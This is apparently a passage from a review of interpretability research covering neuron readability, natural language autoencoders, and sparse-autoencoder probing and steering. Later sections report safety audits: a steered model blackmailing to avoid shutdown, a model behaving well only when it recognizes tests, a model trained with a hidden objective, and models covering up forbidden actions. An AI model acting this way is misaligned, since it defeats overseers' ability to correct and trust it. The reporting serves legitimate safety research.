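The first finding counters the old objection to judging features by their strongest examples. Bricken and colleagues had pointed out that many neurons seem to have one meaning until one examines their weaker activity. If the weaker activity hardly affects the model, perhaps it doesn't matter much that nobody can read it. But a small rise in loss can mean a large drop in ability, as it did when GPT-4 ran on SAE reconstructions, and weak activity may matter more on unusual text than on average.

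The 95% also deserves some caution, because random text is an easy comparison and the partly frozen SAEs scored 88% on a broadly similar test. In a harder and more convincing test, Tigges and colleagues switched neurons off and then replaced their activity with values simulated from the descriptions. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage, at least where the neurons fired strongly. They could also write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

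Two studies by other researchers support the same conclusion. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAEs do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases.

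That example probably explains much of the disagreement, because the neuron is polysemantic when judged by its inputs but has a single function when judged by its output. *NeuronScope* (2026) keeps the older view that polysemantic neurons are widespread. It splits each neuron's activity into several meanings, and describing these separately predicts the activity better than a single description does. Tigges and colleagues also divide neurons into modes, so the two sides differ less in method than in how often they find more than one meaning and whether they think the extra meanings matter.

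### Replies from other researchers

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata's essay drew very enthusiastic reactions online alongside several skeptical ones. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton could be right even if the neurons are readable, since one can know what every part of a machine does and still not know how the machine works. Neel Nanda also disputes the essay's claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

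*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong post by testingthewaters (2026), raises a more specific objection about which texts the results are based on. People want to read networks partly to predict their behavior in unfamiliar situations, so a description that holds on ordinary text may fail where it is most needed. The post suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, patterns the model has to learn within the prompt, strange tokens known to disrupt models, and attempts to get around a model's safety training. One could ask for the same tests in nearly every SAE study.

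The 2023 ratings and the 2026 audits don't directly contradict each other. Jermyn rated neurons across their whole range of activity, in a one-layer model with 512 neurons. The Goodfire researchers studied far larger models with better tools, concentrated on strong activity, and counted related meanings as one. A blind comparison of neurons and SAE latents in the same large model, with the same thresholds and a random control for each, would do more to settle whether neurons are as readable as latents than either set of figures. Even perfectly readable neurons would not make the residual stream readable, since it has no neurons of its own. Reading it would require tracing what the neurons have written into it, or using a dictionary.

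### Replacing the dictionary with a description

Another alternative gives up on fixed units altogether. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the stage between encoder and decoder is a piece of English text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the language model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer $V$, receives an activation $h$ in place of a token's vector and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor $R$, reads only the description and tries to predict the activation. Training reduces

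$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2 .$$

The two copies are first trained on Claude's summaries of text passages, after which their reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to good reconstructions, which raises this to 60–80%. The first stage is essential because without it, some early runs drifted into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving.

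With natural language autoencoders (NLAs), nobody has to label anything, and a description can express relations that a list of latents leaves out. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions had mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that developers now commonly use NLAs in their checks before releasing a model.

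The text is readable by design, so the difficulty moves to whether it is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation. A false sentence can do that as well as a true one. Let $\pi$ be any reversible rule for changing texts, such as swapping "Paris" and "London" wherever they occur. If the verbalizer applies the rule and the reconstructor undoes it, then

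$$R\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(V(h)))\big) = R(V(h)) ,$$

and the error is exactly the same, although every description of Paris now says London. Nothing in the reconstruction error favors the honest version. What favors it is the starting point, together with a penalty for moving too far away from it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information seems to lie in the meaning rather than the exact wording. But this test can't detect a swap like the one above, because these changes preserve the meaning of false statements too.

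Checking the descriptions against the text the model was reading revealed many false statements. For a passage on Korean historical records, a description named a particular source that the passage never mentions. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details, and true claims tended to recur at neighboring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The descriptions mostly agreed with the SAE latents active at the same point, but they were often more specific than the latents, so this agreement can't confirm the details. Claims about what the model is thinking are harder to check because there is no text to compare them with.

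Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trace part of the problem to the squared error. A reconstructor trained on it predicts the average of all the activations that a description could refer to. Suppose activations are single numbers, and one description fits −1 and 1 equally often, while another fits 0 three quarters of the time and −2 or 2 otherwise. The reconstructor predicts 0 for both, with the same expected error. When the activation is 0, both descriptions earn a perfect reward, although the first never fits 0. Lek, Xia and colleagues instead train a model of the whole range of activations that fit a description, and reward the verbalizer for making the actual activation likely under that model. On three families of open models, this kept the gains in useful information and slowed the growth of false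 claims and bad writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so how fast the problem grows may depend on the model or on how false claims are counted.

NLAs also take more compute than SAEs. An NLA needs about 500 tokens to describe each activation, which makes it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, whereas an SAE needs one pass through an encoder. NLAs are also no better than SAEs for counting the concepts in an activation. Their descriptions usually have four or five short paragraphs, but Claude was prompted to give the four or five most important features in its practice summaries, and the verbalizer is prompted to write four or five snippets.

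## Whether the features help to predict and change behaviour

A latent can have a convincing label and still have no effect on what the model does. Researchers test whether latents matter by running the model on the SAE's reconstructions, or by using individual latents to detect something in a text or change the model's output. Simpler tools have often done better than SAEs in these tests.

### Running the model on reconstructions

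The broadest test replaces the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction on every token, lets the later layers run as usual, and measures how much worse the model predicts text. Researchers often report the result as loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{original}}} ,$$

where $L_{\text{deleted}}$ is the loss after setting the activation to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%.

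Loss recovered makes SAEs look better than they are because its baseline is the model with the residual stream deleted, which performs so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.00, deleting the residual stream raises it to 12.00, and running on the SAE's reconstructions raises it to 2.18. Loss recovered is then 98.2%. If the baseline were instead a model that predicts tokens only from how common they are, with a loss of 7.00, the same SAE would score 96.4%.

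Gao and colleagues also asked how much training compute would produce a model with the worse loss. If each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 4%, lowering it from 2.18 to 2.00 takes about two doublings, so the damaged model is only as good as one trained with a quarter of the compute. For GPT-4, the same 98.2% corresponded to only 10% of the compute. The compute figure is more informative because even a small improvement in loss takes a lot of compute late in training.

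Researchers use the term "dark matter" for the part of the activation that the SAE leaves out. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that a linear map from the original activation could predict about half of this error vector and over 90% of the variation in its length. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones. The half that the linear map couldn't predict seemed to contain fewer features not yet represented by a latent, yet it harmed the model's predictions in proportion to its size. So a bigger dictionary of the same kind may never remove all of the error.

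An SAE can have a low reconstruction error and still miss most of the true features. In one synthetic test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Researchers therefore also test whether latents help with tasks that people might want done anyway.

### Detecting concepts that someone has already named

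For detection, the main alternative to SAEs is the linear probe, a classifier that researchers train on labeled examples to predict a property from the activation. A probe can use every dimension of the activation, so it should fit its training data well. Researchers hoped that a classifier built from a few meaningful SAE latents would be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data. That should help most when examples are scarce or mislabeled, or when the classifier is later used on a different kind of text.

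In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoder latents help with prediction on 113 yes-or-no datasets. The tasks ranged from simple ones, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, to subtle ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They took the activation of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text, picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and trained a classifier on those latents. They compared this with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activation. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

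Anyone who trains many SAE probes and reports whichever does best on the test data will sometimes beat the baseline by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the best validation score for each dataset, and checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the test results.

With plenty of balanced data, a practitioner choosing by validation score would have picked a sparse autoencoder (SAE) probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and having that option slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers then cut the training set to as few as two examples and, in a separate test, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes now had the best validation score on up to 40 datasets, but adding them still brought no meaningful improvement on average. They also did worse than logistic regression when the researchers flipped some of the training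 labels.

The results on unfamiliar text are the most damaging, because interpretable latents should have helped there. SAE probes often generalized worse than logistic regression on eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. To see why, the researchers asked a language model to rank eight latents by how relevant their labels were to the task. For recognizing the phrase "living room", the top latent was labelled "mentions of living rooms", while the bottom one concerned materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on unfamiliar text by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for another, but recognizing politicians seemed to need all eight. Irrelevant latents therefore explain part of the failure. The SAE in this experiment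 had an L0 of 114, so having too few active latents may also have contributed.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say they wanted SAEs to do well and were repeatedly misled by promising early results, which disappeared once they found a strong baseline. They also suspect that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how well an SAE does on such tasks.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar result for a single practical task: detecting whether a user wants to do something harmful. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The researchers disguised some harmful prompts with jailbreaks, texts meant to get around a model's safety training. They made other prompts harmless but kept the alarming words, for example by asking only how many words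 the text contained. The classifiers were trained on 4,046 examples. The final test used 3,850 examples, with datasets and tricks that were not in the training data.

A linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. Classifiers using a single SAE latent did much worse and couldn't fit the training set. Adding more latents closed most of the gap on familiar data, but these classifiers still did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

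Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction, to measure the effect of the information the SAE loses separately from the difficulty of choosing latents. This probe scored 0.002 below one trained on the original activation on familiar test data, but 0.048 below on unfamiliar data. After the extra training on chats, the difference was still 0.039. The part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct therefore contains some information that helps a classifier generalize.

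The experiment is less decisive than it looks, because the linear probe scored 0.999, which left SAEs almost no room to do better. Smith and colleagues also admit that, in hindsight, they aren't sure even a perfect SAE should beat a probe on this task, since "harmful intent" may depend on many concepts at once, or on the opinions of whoever labeled the data. SAEs had also helped the team find flaws in the probe's training data. In an early version, only the harmless prompts included questions, which the team noticed because a latent for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts so well. They corrected such flaws before training the final probes. Kantamneni and colleagues, however, had found similar flaws without SAEs, by looking at the passages to which an ordinary probe responded most strongly.

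Most other comparisons found similar results. Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, a safety organization, in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. They also cite an exception from Anthropic, in which SAE latents were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology. That advantage came from taking each latent's maximum over the whole prompt, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that a probe can do about as well by learning which tokens to attend to.

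### Steering

To steer a model, researchers change its activations while it writes and check whether the text changes as intended. With an SAE, they set one latent $j$ to a chosen strength $\alpha$ and usually add the reconstruction error back, so that nothing else changes. The new activation is

$$\hat{x} + (\alpha - f_j)\,d_j + (x - \hat{x}) = x + (\alpha - f_j)\,d_j .$$

The reconstruction cancels out, leaving the original activation plus a multiple of one direction. Steering with an SAE is therefore the same operation as adding any other steering vector, so an SAE helps only if its directions are better or easier to get than those from other methods.

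*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from published labels for the Gemma Scope SAEs. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and an answer that leaves out the concept gets 0 overall. A separate test measured how well each method detected the concept in a text.

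The averages over the four layers were:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

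LoRA fine-tunes a model with little compute by training a small number of extra weights. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detecting a concept and steering the model. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

Choosing the latent with labeled examples made detection much better, though still no better than counting words, and did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but was even worse than the SAEs at steering. Evidently, a direction that can be used to detect a concept does not always make the model write about it.

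Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain at least part of the SAEs' low scores, because the automatic labels tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. Wrong labels hurt only the SAEs, since the other methods learn from texts that are about the concept. If a latent labelled "baseball" actually responds to sports scores, steering with it will fail. But anyone who picks latents by their published labels will have the same problem.

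Later that year Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blamed poor steering results on the choice of latents. They distinguish input features, which detect patterns in the text, from output features, which make particular tokens more likely. One latent in layer 8 of a Gemma model fired on the word "primary". When the researchers strengthened it, the model eventually wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". When they strengthened a latent for hair in layer 22, the model continued a sentence with a girl whose hair was a mess, as intended. Few latents had both roles. Input features were common in the first half of the model, and output features in the last third.

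Their test for output features takes a single run of the model. They strengthen the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether the tokens that its direction promotes become more likely. Removing latents that failed the test raised the scores on AxBench:

| Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
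| SAE, Arad and colleagues, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but the filter accounts for only part of it. At layer 31, three quarters of the gain appeared before any filtering, so that portion must come from other differences in how the two groups ran the test. The filtered average also seems to leave out the concepts whose latents failed, whereas the scores for LoRA and prompting cover every concept.

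In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the latents' labels with the topic tags that users give their questions on Stack Exchange. Using posts from 11 forums, they matched each latent with the tag that its activity predicted best. They kept the 50 best matches per forum and tuned the steering strength separately for each. On several forums, the scores came close to the published score for LoRA, but not to the one for prompting. Adding Arad and colleagues' output test made only a modest difference, and SAEs with few active latents steered no better than those with many.

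This is good evidence that labels were a large part of the problem, but weaker evidence that SAEs match LoRA, because LoRA's score came from the original AxBench concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which suggests that the forum tags are easier concepts, and LoRA might have scored higher with them too. Jørgensen and Hansen answer that SAEs nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept, which easier labels alone wouldn't explain. They don't recommend steering for products and describe it as "controlled damage" to the model. They think it is useful in research for checking that a label describes what a latent causes.

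Feature splitting may also make it harder to choose the right latent. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that there are better ways to steer than picking the latents whose activity correlates best with a behavior. Latents whose directions are close to a linear probe's tend to steer about equally well, so including the fragments of a split feature may help.

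Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of May 2026 shows how little the usual descriptions of a feature reveal about its effects. Two features of a cross-layer transcoder fired on "green" and promoted tokens related to green. When the model answered "What is the color of grass?", suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second changed nothing. This was because the first fed into features for naming colors, including one for saying "green", while the second fed into features for writing color codes. When Anthropic's researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

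They then tested ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt, and they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely they were to be that one. A perfect ranking scores 0, and guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when given the passages that most strongly activated each feature. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes improved this only to 0.446, while adding the features further along instead improved it to 0.381. With all three kinds of information, Claude scored 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, but ordinary descriptions, which use the passages and promoted tokens, were barely better than guessing on them. Such descriptions probably do better on typical features, since the researchers chose these ones because they looked alike.

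Similarly, the J-space swaps changed the model's answers by altering a component that accounts for little of the activation's variance. Neither a good label nor a large share of the activation reliably indicates what a direction will do. The surest way to find out is to change the direction and observe the model's output.

### Finding things that nobody was looking for

Probing and AxBench both start with a concept that someone has already named. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that this is the wrong use for SAEs because they are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. If researchers can name a concept, they can collect examples of it and train a classifier, which will usually beat a matching latent. But they can read a list of active latents even when they don't know what to look for and so can't collect examples.

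This distinction fits most of the results. The SAE latents in the harmful-intent study were poor classifiers, yet one revealed a flaw in the data that the researchers doubt they would have noticed with probes alone. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers can check for such flaws without an SAE for the model they want to study. Because the flaw is in the data, they can run the dataset through an open model that already has published SAEs, such as Gemma 2, and look for latents that separate the classes suspiciously well. This is a modest use of SAEs, but it doesn't require training a new one.

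*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of what SAEs have helped researchers discover about models. Models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and they sometimes plan ahead without writing the plan out.

The best-known example is an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams of researchers to find it. Three teams succeeded, using SAEs alongside other methods such as searching the training data and testing the model in conversation. The fourth team, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. But the game doesn't show that SAEs were necessary, because a simple search of the training data by meaning also worked well.

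Anthropic's researchers describe a more recent audit in the same update as the green features. They had found several features related to desperation and needed a steering experiment to find out which of them affected behaviour. In their test, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognizes the situation as a test and refuses to take part. Strengthening one of the features made the model resort to blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect. The effective feature was the only one that led to features for experiencing and acting on desperation rather than just discussing it.

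The SAE's advantage tends to disappear once auditors know what they are looking for. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misbehavior in existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it had become better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, it misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. Nanda and colleagues note that SAEs did no better for this purpose than ordinary steering vectors, despite years of effort to find cleaner directions using SAEs.

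If recent results hold up, researchers could use individual neurons for much of the exploratory work they now do with SAEs, without training a dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the residual stream, with no extra training or labels. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering with them worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models.

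### How the laboratories responded

In March 2025, the Google DeepMind team announced its harmful-intent results together with its decision to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues write that their own result was disheartening but would not have been enough by itself to justify the decision. Other groups had by then reported negative results on probing, steering and removing dangerous knowledge, and the clear successes were mostly in niche or contrived settings. They argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat the baselines. They expected SAEs to remain good for exploring strange behavior in models, but thought the field had invested too much in them.

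In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and towards problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, using whatever method works. Their main example of what had gone wrong was their work on SAEs. For much of 2024 they had judged progress by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, without knowing what a lower error would allow anyone to do. They say they learned far more from testing SAEs on concrete tasks, even though the results were mostly negative. They now think SAEs are powerful for unsupervised discovery, but that building a dataset works better when researchers already know what they want to study. They concede that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs, and members of the team disagree about how much of it to do.

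Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities too. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main goal used to be to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. The team now focuses on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing how models think at different levels of abstraction.

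Lindsey's first reasons for using interpretability more concern the current needs of safety work. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may no longer reveal what they are doing. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and safety researchers need to work out why. Lindsey adds that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so it is important to understand what such training changes inside the model. These reasons do not necessarily support building ever larger dictionaries.

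Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a co-author of the studies on hedging and overly sparse SAEs, thinks the disappointment has gone too far. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, he concedes that SAEs still explain only about 80% of the variance, that many of their latents are unreadable, and that they did not help his own interpretability research at all. But he considers them the best attempt so far at finding the concepts a model uses, and he believes that finding those concepts is the only way to understand fully how language models think.

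His answer to the problem of dark matter is that researchers can treat the SAE's error as a separate component alongside the latents when they trace how a model reached an answer. If the error matters for that answer, they know the SAE has missed something. If it doesn't, they can trust the explanation despite the incomplete reconstruction. Anthropic used this approach in its studies of how Claude models produce particular answers. He also thinks the readable latents from untrained networks mostly show that automatic labeling is still bad, and he expects it to improve as language models get better at writing specific descriptions.

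The error component is a good reply to the complaint that reconstructions are incomplete, but it doesn't address the probing results, in which simpler methods worked better. Garriga-Alonso's claim that finding concepts is the only way forward also doesn't favor SAEs, since neurons or some other dictionary might reveal the same concepts. A better SAE would help his case, and he lists some ideas for building one. For example, an SAE could use the preceding tokens to decide which latents to activate, or researchers could train that choice with reinforcement learning. He also suggests that SAEs may start working once someone finds a more accurate account of how models represent concepts, such as points lying between several extremes instead of along single directions.
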